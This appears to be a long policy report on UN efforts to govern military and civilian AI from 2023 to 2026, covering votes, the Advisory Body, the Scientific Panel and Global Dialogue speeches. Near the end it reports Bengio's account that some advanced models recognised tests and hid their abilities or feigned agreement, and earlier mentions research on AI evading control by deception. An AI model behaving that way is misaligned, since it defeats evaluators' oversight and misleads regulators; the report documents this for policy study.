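The General Assembly took up the question separately in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Its voting record shows that it adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, notes that all the nuclear weapon states either opposed the resolution or abstained.

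The United Kingdom therefore withheld its support even though it had promised human control of its own arsenal. These votes are evidence of whether a government will let the Assembly influence how it manages its weapons, but we cannot conclude from them that it wants machines to make nuclear decisions. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, describes the resolution as a cautious step towards reducing risk, held back by rivalry and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. RSIS is somewhat more hopeful and argues that the resolution gives governments a platform for further talks on human oversight.

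### Existing law or new rules

Much of the dispute over rules concerned the word "responsible", which appears in the titles of two voluntary initiatives outside the UN, both dating from 2023. The Netherlands and South Korea launched the series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and the US led the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. Ten of the 31 states reported that they had joined the declaration.

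UN staff wrote in their summary that "several States" opposed norms of responsible use because the concept lacked consensus. In the annex, only Iran and Russia clearly oppose them. Mexico came close, warning that the word "responsible" should not be read as tacit acceptance of autonomous military AI. Someone who read only the summary could easily overestimate how many states were opposed.

Iran and Russia both rejected the word but disagreed about existing law. Russia said existing law is sufficient, as it does in the expert group, and considered even voluntary rules of conduct premature. Iran thought it was too early to say that existing law fully applies, and wanted states to conclude binding agreements.

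Iran found the word "responsible" too abstract and proposed replacing "responsible application" with "peaceful application". Its own term is also vague, because Iran accepted that armed forces could use AI peacefully "under the proper circumstances" without saying what those were. It is unclear, for example, whether software that schedules repairs for an army at war would qualify.

Russia also rejected the term "meaningful human control". It would let either a human operator or "an upper-level control system" intervene and switch off an AI-based weapon. That system could be another machine, so a person would not necessarily be in charge. Most of Russia's reply was about weapons and military equipment, although the UN had asked mainly about other uses.

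China called on all countries, "especially the major Powers", not to seek absolute military superiority through AI. It also wanted assurances that no state would use the technology to invade others or pursue hegemony. Its practical proposals were milder and included testing, training, stricter management of riskier systems, and national laws adapted to each country's conditions. China did not ask for a treaty in this reply.

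India and Israel wrote shorter replies and did not name a particular danger. Both objected to stigmatising the technology. India supported appropriate regulation of how armed forces use AI, as long as it did not cover the underlying technology or restrict access for development. It is preparing a framework to evaluate the trustworthiness of its own military AI. Israel listed practices based partly on the US-led declaration, including legal reviews and senior officials' oversight of systems whose failure could have grave consequences.

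France proposed putting existing law into practice. It would repeat a weapon's legal review whenever new components significantly changed the weapon's effects. This matters for AI because a software update can alter a system long after its first approval. France also wanted to protect research from overly broad prohibitions.

The Netherlands argued that more human control does not always make military AI more responsible, and that the right amount depends on the situation. For instance, a system may have to operate by itself in a hostile environment. This is a reasonable point about design, but it means outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a state has kept enough control.

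South Korea considered binding rules premature while governments lacked a shared understanding of responsible military AI. It feared that too much attention to risk would stifle innovation. The United Kingdom was more open to new commitments. It warned that AI may shorten decision times and require responses "at machine speed", and suggested norms of behaviour, new communication channels between states and arms control agreements that take account of military AI.

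| Government | Rules it favoured | Forum it favoured |
|---|---|---|
| China | International guidelines and national laws | United Nations, with wide participation |
| France | Principles for applying existing law | One dedicated process, perhaps in the First Committee |
| India | Regulation of uses, not of the technology | None named |
| Iran | Binding agreements | United Nations, by consensus |
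| Israel | Voluntary good practice | Inclusive talks, with no UN body named |
| Netherlands | Flexible safeguards | Global talks that include companies and researchers |
| Pakistan | Guidelines and negotiated limits | Existing UN disarmament bodies |
| Russia | Nothing beyond existing law | Expert group and Disarmament Commission |
| South Korea | No binding rules yet | UN bodies alongside outside initiatives |
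| United Kingdom | Norms, communication channels and possibly arms control | UN talks alongside outside initiatives |

### A new process or the existing forums

Governments broadly agreed that they should keep talking but disagreed about where. Egypt wanted a single new platform under the UN. It objected to using the expert group on autonomous weapons because not every state belongs to the weapons convention and the group's mandate is too narrow. Singapore was open to a working group that all UN members could join, and Switzerland wanted regular UN meetings with companies and researchers present.

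Russia considered the expert group the best forum and opposed creating another. It would send any remaining questions to the Disarmament Commission, a UN body that drafts recommendations. Keeping the subject in the expert group, which decides by consensus, would have preserved Russia's veto. France also wanted consensus decisions, but it supported a dedicated process. It argued that the states which develop and use these systems must take part, because rules they had rejected would have little effect on the battlefield.

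Pakistan preferred to divide the work among existing bodies. The Conference on Disarmament would handle nuclear risks, the Disarmament Commission would write guidelines, the First Committee would review regular reports on the technology, and the expert group would continue with autonomous weapons. Each body would have a clear task, but a government that wanted to delay could do so in any of the four, three of which work by consensus.

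Governments disagreed about the voluntary initiatives outside the UN. Japan strongly supported them, and Germany thought that existing international processes offered an excellent framework. South Korea considered work inside and outside the UN complementary. Russia called the summits divisive. Pakistan saw some value in the outside initiatives but noted that they lack universal participation and the legitimacy of a UN process.

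Both sides had a point. The Netherlands and 57 other countries agreed on a text at the first REAIM summit in 2023. But the states that most worry their neighbours may be the least likely to sign such a text.

Support for the summits later fell. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that only 35 of 80 states signed the recommendations of the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. The drop from 58 signatories in 2023 is only a rough measure because the two texts differ, but it weakens the argument that voluntary declarations were making a UN process unnecessary.

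Guterres sided with the supporters of a new process, recommending that the Assembly take concrete steps in its next session towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. The Assembly agreed to something much smaller in resolution 80/58, adopted on 1 December 2025, which provided for a three-day informal meeting in Geneva, according to UNODA.

The First Committee had approved the draft of resolution 80/58 on 6 November by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States and Russia opposed both this text and the one on nuclear command, which received 115 votes in favour and 8 against that day, with 44 abstentions. Russia's vote on 80/58 was consistent with its objection to additional forums. The annex contains no similar explanation for the American vote, which is harder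 to understand because the United States had led one of the voluntary initiatives.

In committee, 51 fewer governments supported the nuclear text than the general text. The nuclear text concerned the weapons of a few states, while a government could support the general text without accepting any particular limit on its armed forces.

### The exchanges of June 2026

Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls the Geneva exchanges the first such gathering under UN auspices. Both states and non-governmental organisations took part. According to the agenda, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the first session was meant to give participants a shared starting point, including an overview of the 2025 report. The replies annexed to that report thus became material for a discussion that included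 governments that had not submitted one.

At the meeting, India's ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, said that accountability for decisions on the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", NDTV reports. Peru and South Korea had used very similar words in their 2025 replies, while India's reply had discussed human judgement and oversight without mentioning accountability. Singh also repeated India's call for developing countries to have fair access to AI.

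It is uncertain whether the exchanges will lead to anything permanent. *AI in the Military Domain*, published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) in July 2026, argues that they could develop into a single forum for military AI and related issues. It lists the patchwork of existing initiatives and the great powers' reluctance to make rules together as obstacles. A single forum would replace the patchwork, but the great powers could still be reluctant to make rules there.

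## The Advisory Body and the talks that followed, 2023 to 2025

The consultations on weapons and military AI did not cover the general-purpose systems that companies develop for civilian use. António Guterres first asked a group of experts for proposals on these systems, and governments then decided in two rounds of negotiation which to adopt.

### Experts in a personal capacity

The High-level Advisory Body on AI had 38 members and a member secretary, drawn from governments, companies, universities and civil society. They included Omar Sultan Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, and James Manyika, a Google executive who co-chaired the body with Carme Artigas, a former Spanish official. All served in a personal capacity, so Al Olama's name on a report did not commit his government. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the body's final report, describes itself as a "majority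 consensus" that no member had to endorse in full.

Governments had some influence over the Advisory Body's membership because they could nominate candidates. Other candidates came through a public call, and Guterres chose the members. According to the body's timeline, there were more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries.

The UN AI Advisory Body's first report, *Interim Report* (2023), argued that AI has a "global governance deficit" and that the UN has a role in closing it. The report mostly described functions that international institutions should perform, without designing the institutions. A summary posted by eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, lists regular assessments of AI, harmonised standards, monitoring of risks, coordinated emergency responses and binding norms on accountability.

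In the final report, published in September 2024, the members turned these functions into seven proposals: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a capacity-building network, a global fund, a framework for training data and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. They also considered an international AI agency, which their terms of reference allowed them to propose, but did not recommend one for the time being. They left enforcement to be considered later if the risks became more acute. The members had therefore set aside their most demanding ideas before governments began negotiating the details of the panel and the dialogue.

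In its final report, the UN AI Advisory Body listed possible reasons for starting a formal process on enforceable limits, including "the prospect of uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems being developed". Another was any sign of "superintelligence", which the members did not see in the systems of 2024. They warned that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to emerge. The members were 39 individuals, and governments could adopt the panel and the dialogue without agreeing with any of these views.

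### The consultation on the interim report

Anyone could comment on the interim report through an online form until 31 March 2024. *AI Body Interim Report Feedback* (2024), a submission by the trade group ACT | The App Association, shows that the form had six boxes of up to 3,000 characters each, for opportunities, risks, guiding principles, institutional functions, other comments on international governance, and anything else. A respondent could write roughly 3,000 words in total, about ten times as much as the 2026 form allowed for explaining a choice of themes.

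Governments could use the form too. "Governmental" was the first option in the list of sectors, and respondents chose their location from a list of all member states. But the form was available only in English, according to eTrade for all, and this may have discouraged some ministries.

The UN AI Advisory Body reported more than 250 written submissions, from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals. It did not say how many came from governments, but it presumably counted any government submissions among the organisations. The form carried a notice that submissions "may be made public", but few are easy to find except those that respondents published themselves.

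The European Union's comments are the only reply from governments with a clear public record. The title and date of the Austrian Parliament's *Interim report from the United Nations High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) indicate that officials from the member states heard a presentation of the interim report on 20 February 2024. The draft reply, which appears in the Austrian Parliament's *European Union comments on the Interim Report* (2024), is dated 22 March. The member states' ambassadors approved it on 27 March, four days before the deadline. The Council of the European Union's *Summary Record, Permanent Representatives Committee* (2024) lists it among the items they approved without discussion.

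These records contain the title and number of the EU's comments but not their text. They are good evidence that the 27 governments agreed on a common reply, but they don't show which proposals the governments liked.

The OECD (2024), an organisation of mostly rich countries, also replied. Its working party on AI governance and its secretariat drafted the reply in consultation with others. The OECD attached a disclaimer that the opinions did not necessarily reflect the official views of its member countries, so we cannot count the reply as theirs.

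Most governments that commented probably did so at meetings. The Advisory Body presented the interim report to member states on 12 January 2024 and updated them on 25 March and 22 April. It also met the Latin American and Caribbean states in May. An annex to the final report lists these events by date and region but does not record what governments said.

Respondents outside government held very different views. ACT wanted flexible, risk-based rules and referred readers to its own policy document in all five boxes it filled. AlgorithmWatch's *If you want to help humanity, don't fall for “AI” hype* (2024) accused the Advisory Body of constructing a "false balance" between risks and opportunities. Apollo Research's *Interim Report* (2024) came from a non-profit organisation that tests whether AI systems can evade human control, for example by deceiving their users or designers.

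Joanna Bryson, who teaches AI governance at the Hertie School in Berlin, wanted the report to say less about that danger. In her reply, *AI Is Not a Unitary Actor*, she proposed rewording a sentence on "rogue" AI to say that nobody could entirely rule out a system temporarily escaping control. Her version added that this had arguably already happened in airline pricing anomalies and stock market "flash crashes", but that people had so far resolved such problems quickly. She asked the Advisory Body to embrace binding rules but not the idea of an existential threat. She also objected that much of the report would weaken national sovereignty, an argument that governments took up in the later negotiations.

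### The Global Digital Compact

The first negotiation produced the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology annexed to General Assembly resolution 79/1. Governments and others had sent written inputs on seven themes, including the regulation of AI. The call for inputs closed on 30 April 2023, almost six months before the Advisory Body first met. Those inputs can show what a government thought about regulating AI in general, but they are not comments on the experts' proposals.

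The final report also came late for the compact. The Advisory Body published it on 19 September 2024, according to *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), an analysis by the advocacy group Global Partners Digital. Heads of state adopted the compact by consensus three days later, which left no time to negotiate over the report's wording, so the panel and the dialogue must already have been in the compact's drafts. The interim report, available since the previous December, probably influenced the compact more.

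In the compact, governments promised to create both bodies but left most of their design for later. The panel would promote scientific understanding by assessing AI's impacts, risks and opportunities. The dialogue would involve governments and "all relevant stakeholders", the UN's term for companies, researchers, civil society groups and anyone else with an interest.

The proposed fund made less progress. Governments did not agree to set it up, but asked Guterres for options for voluntary financing of AI capacity-building that took the proposal into account. They also asked him to propose a coordinating office that would build on the existing office of his technology envoy. That office became the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies at the start of 2025, with a remit much wider than AI.

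### The proposals in the 2025 negotiation

Spain and Costa Rica led the second negotiation, on how the panel and the dialogue would work. Member states gave their views at consultations on 17 January and 19 February 2025, and other participants had a session on 18 February. The UN's three-page *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), dated 28 February, gives the main ideas from these meetings without naming the governments behind them. A first full draft and several revisions followed.

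The Advisory Body had wanted the scientific panel to publish an annual report, a quarterly digest on uses of AI for development, and extra reports on emerging risks. By February 2025 the plan no longer included the quarterly digests. The panel would assess AI at least once a year, publish shorter briefs when it saw fit, and give "early warnings" about rapidly evolving technologies. It could also start research on gaps in capacity-building.

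Resolution 79/325, adopted in August, gave the panel a more modest task. The panel's main product is one annual report that synthesises existing research and informs policy without prescribing it. It also updates the General Assembly up to twice a year, as the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, explained in a June 2026 meeting transcribed by the UN. The panel can still warn governments about a new danger, but only if others have already studied it.

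The Advisory Body had proposed that the policy dialogue meet twice a year, with one meeting devoted more to opportunities and the other more to risks. It also proposed letting governments voluntarily report serious AI incidents that exceeded their agencies' capacity to respond. The elements paper required only one meeting a year, with non-binding outputs, and did not mention incidents. In the resolution, governments settled on an annual meeting that ends with a summary by the co-chairs.

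Losing the incident reports arguably matters more than losing a second meeting, which would mostly have meant more speeches. Governments could have learned from one another's reports of what had gone wrong. The Advisory Body had compared the idea to how states share information about nuclear safety and disease outbreaks.

The elements paper left out the fund that the Advisory Body had wanted. The fund would have taken money and in-kind contributions from public and private sources, and paid for shared computing power, data sets and testing tools. The Advisory Body's members wanted to "put a floor under the AI divide", but they did not promise every country access to the most advanced computing, which even rich countries struggle to obtain. By then the AI office had shrunk to a secretariat "located within the UN" to support the two new bodies.

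| Proposal | Advisory Body, September 2024 | Elements paper, February 2025 | Resolution 79/325, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Annual report, quarterly digests, reports on new risks | Annual assessments, early warnings, optional briefs | One annual report and up to two updates a year |
| Policy dialogue | Twice a year, with voluntary reports of incidents | At least once a year, with non-binding outputs | Once a year, with a summary by the co-chairs |
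| Global fund | Public and private money for computing, data and tools | Not included | Not created |
| AI office | New office reporting to the Secretary-General | Secretariat within the UN | No separate AI office |

Developing countries had the most to gain from the fund, and continued to ask for other kinds of help. In June 2025 China and the Group of 77 (G77), a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, said they could not support the draft as it stood. According to GPD's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), they wanted institutions that would prioritize helping developing countries shape their own AI policies and laws.

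### Who appoints the panel

The Advisory Body recommended independent experts but did not specify who should choose them. In the elements paper, a selection committee would oversee an open nomination process. The first revision of the draft resolution similarly included an independent appointment committee. The second revision gave states a larger role, which GPD called "a clear regression".

The disagreement was broadly between Western and developing countries, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, by researchers at CSIS, a Washington think tank. Many Western governments wanted an independent, expert-led process based on merit, while many governments of the Global South emphasised sovereignty and the right of states to shape the panel. CSIS bases this on speeches at the launch and at the adoption of the resolution. This account fits the G77's position in June,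 although neither CSIS nor GPD identifies the delegations that asked for the change in the second revision.

Both positions have merit. If governments choose the panel, they may reward loyalty or exclude researchers who criticise them. But someone would also have to appoint an independent committee, and governments left out of earlier AI initiatives had reason to fear that it would favour experts from the countries with the most AI research.

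Under the resolution, the Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 people, and the General Assembly appoints them, so governments have the final say as a group. The Assembly can decide by vote, so no single government can veto a candidate the way one could under the consensus rule in the expert group on autonomous weapons. The first co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a journalist, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist. Neither represents a government, which is mildly reassuring about the panel's independence.

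The second revision also strengthened states' position in the dialogue. GPD reported that it confined other participants to a single plenary segment, whereas the first revision had opened the dialogue fully to them. This fits with Natorski (2025). *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI diplomacy may appear to include everyone equally while states keep the decisive role in setting agendas and negotiating commitments.

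### Military AI and human rights

The limit to non-military AI came late, in the second revision of the draft resolution. The elements paper had not excluded military AI. The Advisory Body had devoted three of its expert sessions to peace and security and discussed autonomous weapons in its final report, although it wanted the proposed AI office to focus on civilian uses.

CSIS interprets the exclusion as a sign that states prefer to discuss military uses in separate security forums. That is plausible, since the Assembly had ordered its own consultation on military AI only months earlier. GPD objected that the exclusion could remove many systems with both civilian and military uses from the new bodies' work. For instance, a government might argue that the panel should not examine a facial recognition system because its army also uses it. Neither CSIS nor GPD names the governments that requested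 the exclusion.

The wording on human rights changed more than once. The Advisory Body's proposal listed furthering the "respect, protection and fulfilment of all human rights" as one purpose of the dialogue. The elements paper changed this to "promotion and respect", and its part about the scientific panel did not mention human rights. Dropping "protection" matters because, in human rights law, a state's duty to "protect" people includes protecting them from companies, which develop most advanced AI.

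The word "protection" returned in the resolution, where the respect, protection and promotion of human rights is one of the dialogue's seven themes. GPD had also noticed stronger language on human rights in the second revision, but complained that the draft had no clear connection to the bodies that hold governments to account, such as the UN human rights office and the regular reviews of each state's record. Without one, participants can discuss violations in the dialogue, but nobody has to follow them up.

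### The launch and the American objection

The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, so there is no count of supporters and opponents. In the UN's *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms*, Guterres's spokesman called the decision a significant step forward. Governments stated their views more clearly a month later, when they met in New York on 25 September 2025 to launch the dialogue.

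Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, spoke for the European Union (2025) and its member states, calling the launch a milestone and thanking Spain and Costa Rica. Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China, wanted the dialogue to take meaningful steps against inequalities in AI infrastructure and skills. According to CSIS, China itself warned that week that AI governance could become "a game of the club of wealthy nations".

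China's warning resembled the Advisory Body's main argument for involving the UN. Its experts had examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them, while 118, mainly in the Global South, took part in none. Guterres made the same case when he said every country would now have a seat at the table.

The United States did not attend the launch. The day before, in the Security Council, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS describes the United States as the only country to push back, and notes that earlier administrations had welcomed or led several international AI initiatives.

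CSIS traces the objection to the Trump administration's July AI Action Plan, which argued that international bodies often promote "burdensome regulations" and are vulnerable to Chinese influence. The administration preferred to spread American standards by exporting American technology. On this view, a UN forum gives China and others a chance to influence rules that the United States could otherwise set through the market.

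American companies did not follow their government's example. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, attended the launch and called for investment to close the gaps between countries. Meta also took part, but it encouraged other governments to follow the American plan.

The panel writes reports and the dialogue's outputs are not binding, so Kratsios's phrase "centralized control" does not describe the two bodies well. In June 2026 the European Union still thought it necessary to say in its *EU Statement* (2026) that the panel "is not a regulatory body". The American objection makes more sense as a worry about influence, since UN reports and discussions can shape national laws without binding anyone. CSIS thought the American refusal substantially reduced the dialogue's near-term relevance, because meaningful global governance is difficult without the leading AI power.

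## The 2026 submissions to the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly gave the Global Dialogue seven themes in resolution 79/325. Before the first meeting, the co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, invited governments and everyone else to choose the most urgent ones. Governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The questionnaire was too crude to establish that governments care less about AI's dangers than other groups do, and many of the ministers' speeches in Geneva in July 2026 suggest that they don't.

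### The questionnaire

Most of the questions were open-ended. Respondents said what would make the first meeting a success, how gaps in governance affected their country or sector, which existing initiatives the Dialogue should build on, and whose voices were missing. They could also name issues that the seven themes had left out, so a government worried about losing control of advanced AI could raise that concern there.

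One question was multiple choice. The OECD (2026), which sent its own reply, reproduced the wording, which was about "priorities for urgent action". Respondents could choose at most four themes:

- safety, including security and trustworthiness;
- capacity-building;
- AI's effects on society, the economy, ethics, culture and language, along with its technical implications;
- interoperability, meaning that different countries' rules can work together;
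- human rights;
- human oversight, together with transparency and accountability;
- open-source software, open data and open AI models.

The four-theme limit forced respondents to leave something out, which is useful because few governments would otherwise leave safety or human rights unticked. But a tick shows only that a theme made the top four. A ministry that considers safety overwhelmingly important and ranks capacity-building fourth ticks the same two boxes as a ministry with the opposite view.

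Small differences can also decide the order. Suppose 60 governments replied, and 50 ticked capacity-building while 48 ticked safety. Capacity-building would rank higher, but at least 38 governments would have ticked both. If every respondent used all four choices, an average of 57% would tick each theme, so a theme in the middle of the ranking could have majority support.

Concerns about danger were spread over several themes. A government worried about machines acting without supervision might have chosen human oversight, while one worried about police surveillance might have chosen human rights. A government that wanted to register all such concerns would have used three of its four choices. Capacity-building, by contrast, was a single theme covering topics from school lessons to supercomputers.

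The full question was about priorities for urgent action "and active engagement by your entity", which encouraged respondents to choose something they could work on themselves. A government with no advanced AI company on its territory can train its officials, but it has little power to make a Californian company test a model. It might therefore tick capacity-building and leave out safety, even if it considers safety at least as important.

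### What the UN reported

The ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, coordinated the meeting's secretariat with UNESCO. It published the main results on the opening day in *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). It reported that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first and that most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high, as did AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural and linguistic implications.

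The ITU described support for continuing the process as an area of consensus because more than 500 submissions called for it. "Consensus" is a generous description, since that is only about a third of the 1,532 submissions that had arrived by the deadline. The other respondents may not have raised the subject, though, so we can't count them as opponents.

The ITU gave no percentages, and the UN does not appear to have published them or the number of governments that replied. Without these figures, we cannot tell how many more governments chose capacity-building than safety. We also cannot tell whether the governments that replied resemble those that did not. If most of those that replied were developing countries, the ranking mainly reflects what developing countries want.

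Joint replies make the ranking even harder to interpret. On 8 April the European Union told the co-chairs that it and its member states were preparing a written input. If 27 European governments sent one form together and 27 African governments sent one each, the African priorities would count 27 times as much in the ranking as the European ones.

Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the written inputs came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society groups sent more than any other group. The preference for safety among respondents outside government was therefore probably not confined to Western charities and companies, although only a breakdown by both region and type of respondent could confirm this.

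The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published the briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, in which Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) treat the result as a split between governments and nearly everyone else. They ask how international bodies should weigh the two priorities. "Split" may be too strong, since many governments could have ticked both themes.

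### What governments asked for in Geneva

Governments' reasons are clearer in the speeches than in the ranking. More than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Most speakers had three minutes before the microphone switched off, while heads of state and speakers for groups had five. The UN's automatic transcripts of the two governmental sessions are titled *Setting the Scene* (6 July) and *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* (7 July).

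Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, called AI "first and foremost a development issue". It wanted capacity-building to go beyond isolated training courses and strengthen universities, research centres and regulators. It also asked for voluntary financing and for a Dialogue that leads to practical work as well as an exchange of views.

Developing countries still wanted the global fund that the Advisory Body had proposed. Pakistan and Zimbabwe both supported it, and Pakistan called inclusion without investment "an empty promise". António Guterres said he would soon send the General Assembly his recommendations on the fund. He also said that more than 20 states had nominated centres for a UN-supported capacity-building network.

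Malawi's minister said others expect the country to meet the same standards for governing AI as richer countries, even though it has unreliable electricity, little foreign investment, and data and devices that many people cannot afford. He said Malawi could "accept unacceptable risks or be left behind". The country asked for investment in energy, computing power and skills.

Kenya also raised fairness, warning that developing countries would remain consumers of technology designed elsewhere while "bearing risks and harms they did not create". It wanted affordable computing, open data and a common baseline for safety. It plans to train 20,000 public officers in AI and government by 2027.

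The Maldives, with about half a million people spread over a thousand islands, hoped that AI would help people far from the capital receive the same public services as everyone else. It asked the countries that lead in AI to build the technology "as a bridge, not as a wall". It wanted investment in data systems and institutions to come before investment in applications.

Indonesia summed up its position as "capacity before compliance". Its minister objected to a single set of rules for countries at different levels of development, rather than to regulation itself. Indonesia already restricts children's access to high-risk online platforms until they are 16, and she said platforms had reportedly deactivated five million accounts in five months.

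India said that countries of the Global South "must first close the glaring capacity gaps" before they can participate meaningfully in governing AI. In the same speech, it listed human oversight, human rights and the prevention of misuse as the foundations of responsible governance. It also called the Dialogue "a deciding forum", which overstates the Dialogue's powers.

China emphasised every country's equal right to develop AI and benefit from it. It argued that Chinese open-source models had made AI cheaper and easier to adopt. It mentioned unforeseen risks without naming any, and proposed ethics reviews and a balance between development and safety. China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with provisional headquarters in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it later in July.

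Zambia spoke for the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, through which China said it would help other countries. The group urged states not to apply unilateral economic measures that violate international law, presumably referring to American restrictions on technology exports. It also asked countries to share data from safety tests and tools for assessing risk.

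Brazil did not speak in either governmental session. Uruguay spoke for the G77, which includes Brazil, and Senegal named Brazil as a participant in the capacity-building network. The co-chairs closed the second session with speakers still waiting, so a government's absence from the transcripts doesn't necessarily mean it chose not to speak.

The European Union came closer than most participants to giving safety and capacity-building equal weight. According to Digital Watch's *AI governance priorities outlined by EU at UN dialogue*, in May the EU wanted the meeting to focus on responsible innovation, human rights, capacity-building and interoperability. It also wanted institutions to prepare for agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own), surveillance and harmful AI-generated content.

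In its July speech, available in full in *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the European Union warned of a "race to the bottom" in which developers pursue technological advances whatever the consequences. It named dangers including the manipulation of children, attacks on power grids and financial instability. But it defined success modestly, as more clarity about opportunities and challenges, and evidence that participants were willing to keep working together.

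Other governments added more specific requests or plans:

| Government | What it wanted or planned | What it said about safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | A study for a possible global AI treaty | Countries should cooperate on AI-related risks |
| Chile | An international network for testing AI under common rules | Governance should come from knowledge, not fear |
| Eswatini | Computing access, research capacity and local innovation | AI must not set its own growth path outside human authority |
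| Germany | A national AI safety and security institute | Developers must build safety in from the start |
| Rwanda | Infrastructure, skills, financing and harmonised African rules | Named no particular danger |
| Singapore | Standard methods for testing generative AI | Much about AI risks is still unknown |
| United Kingdom | UN help with evidence, principles and expertise | The Scientific Panel can give countries a shared view of risks |
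| Zimbabwe | A global fund and mutual recognition of ethics standards | Governance guarantees trust |

### The American speech

The United States missed the Dialogue's launch but spoke in Geneva. It sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, while many other governments sent ministers. Aneja and Gupta describe the country as absent or peripheral, and "peripheral" is more accurate.

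Strickland argued that people will benefit from AI only if they adopt it widely. She said governments could speed up adoption by using AI in their own services and by giving the public reasons to trust it, including accountability when someone misapplies it. She offered partner countries the "full AI stack", which roughly means American chips, data centres, models and applications. She did not mention the UN's role, capacity-building or the Scientific Panel's report.

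On security, she said that companies, unlike governments, know where AI development is heading. She called voluntary cooperation between them "the only AI security approach agile enough" to deal with new problems without stifling innovation. Tanner and colleagues give the example of an executive order of June 2026, under which developers can voluntarily give the American government up to 30 days' access to certain advanced models before release.

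The European Union made almost the same argument about trust but reached a different conclusion. It said there would be "no adoption without trust in the technology" and presented its binding rules for risky systems as a way to earn that trust. If companies know more than governments, as Strickland said, governments have a reason to involve them, but also a reason to require disclosure, because a government that depends on voluntary information may not learn what a company would rather not share.

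Small countries could work with both the United States and the UN on AI. Costa Rica and El Salvador both took prominent roles in the Dialogue after joining Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, in June.

### The Scientific Panel's warning

Delegates had a new assessment of AI, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The 59-page report came out on 1 July, and the panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027. According to the United Nations (2026), the panel warned that current safeguards "cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities".

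Tanner and colleagues report that the panel found the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The panel also said that governments need evidence before they act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's co-chairs, told delegates that there were still no known technical guarantees that AI would follow human instructions, norms or laws. In tests, some advanced models had recognised that they were being evaluated and had hidden their abilities or pretended to agree with the tester. Testing is a common safeguard, but if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a regulator can learn little from the result about how the model will behave in use.

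His fellow co-chair, Maria Ressa, said the report contained only what all 40 members could accept, "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She gave the example of an AI model that had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The same ability can help a defender repair software or an attacker break into it.

The panel's findings also support the governments that put capacity first. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* stresses the panel's view that countries will not share AI's benefits fairly unless governments invest in infrastructure, people and institutions.

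One of Ressa's examples concerned both safety and capacity. Machine translation into Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, had turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A health ministry with Tigrinya-speaking testers could catch such an error before a hospital used the software, but one without them would have to rely on a foreign company that may never have tested the language properly.

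### The co-chairs' four points

After the meeting, López and Tammsaar published a summary in which they identified four areas of "emerging convergence". The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces them. The meeting also had four themes, which the United Nations (2026) had announced in June, and the points match them fairly closely:

| Theme of the meeting | Closest point in the summary |
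|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | AI holds great promise if people weigh opportunities against risks and countries build capacity as well as gaining access |
| Bridging AI divides | Gaps in computing, data, skills and institutions persist, and closing them requires investment and cooperation |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Nobody can govern AI alone, so countries need inclusive and interoperable approaches |
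| Human rights | Everyone must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout AI's life cycle |

Safety lost more prominence than any other topic between the themes and the conclusions. The third theme covered both safe AI and interoperability, but only interoperability clearly appears in the four points. Risk appears as something to weigh against opportunity, and harm mainly in connection with children. None of the points includes the panel's warning that safeguards are falling behind.

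The four points record where the co-chairs saw agreement, so an omission does not mean that delegates ignored a subject. Governments could easily agree that gaps in computing and skills exist, because capacity-building need not restrict anyone. Agreeing that safeguards were inadequate would have raised the question of who should strengthen them, and the American and European speakers gave different answers.

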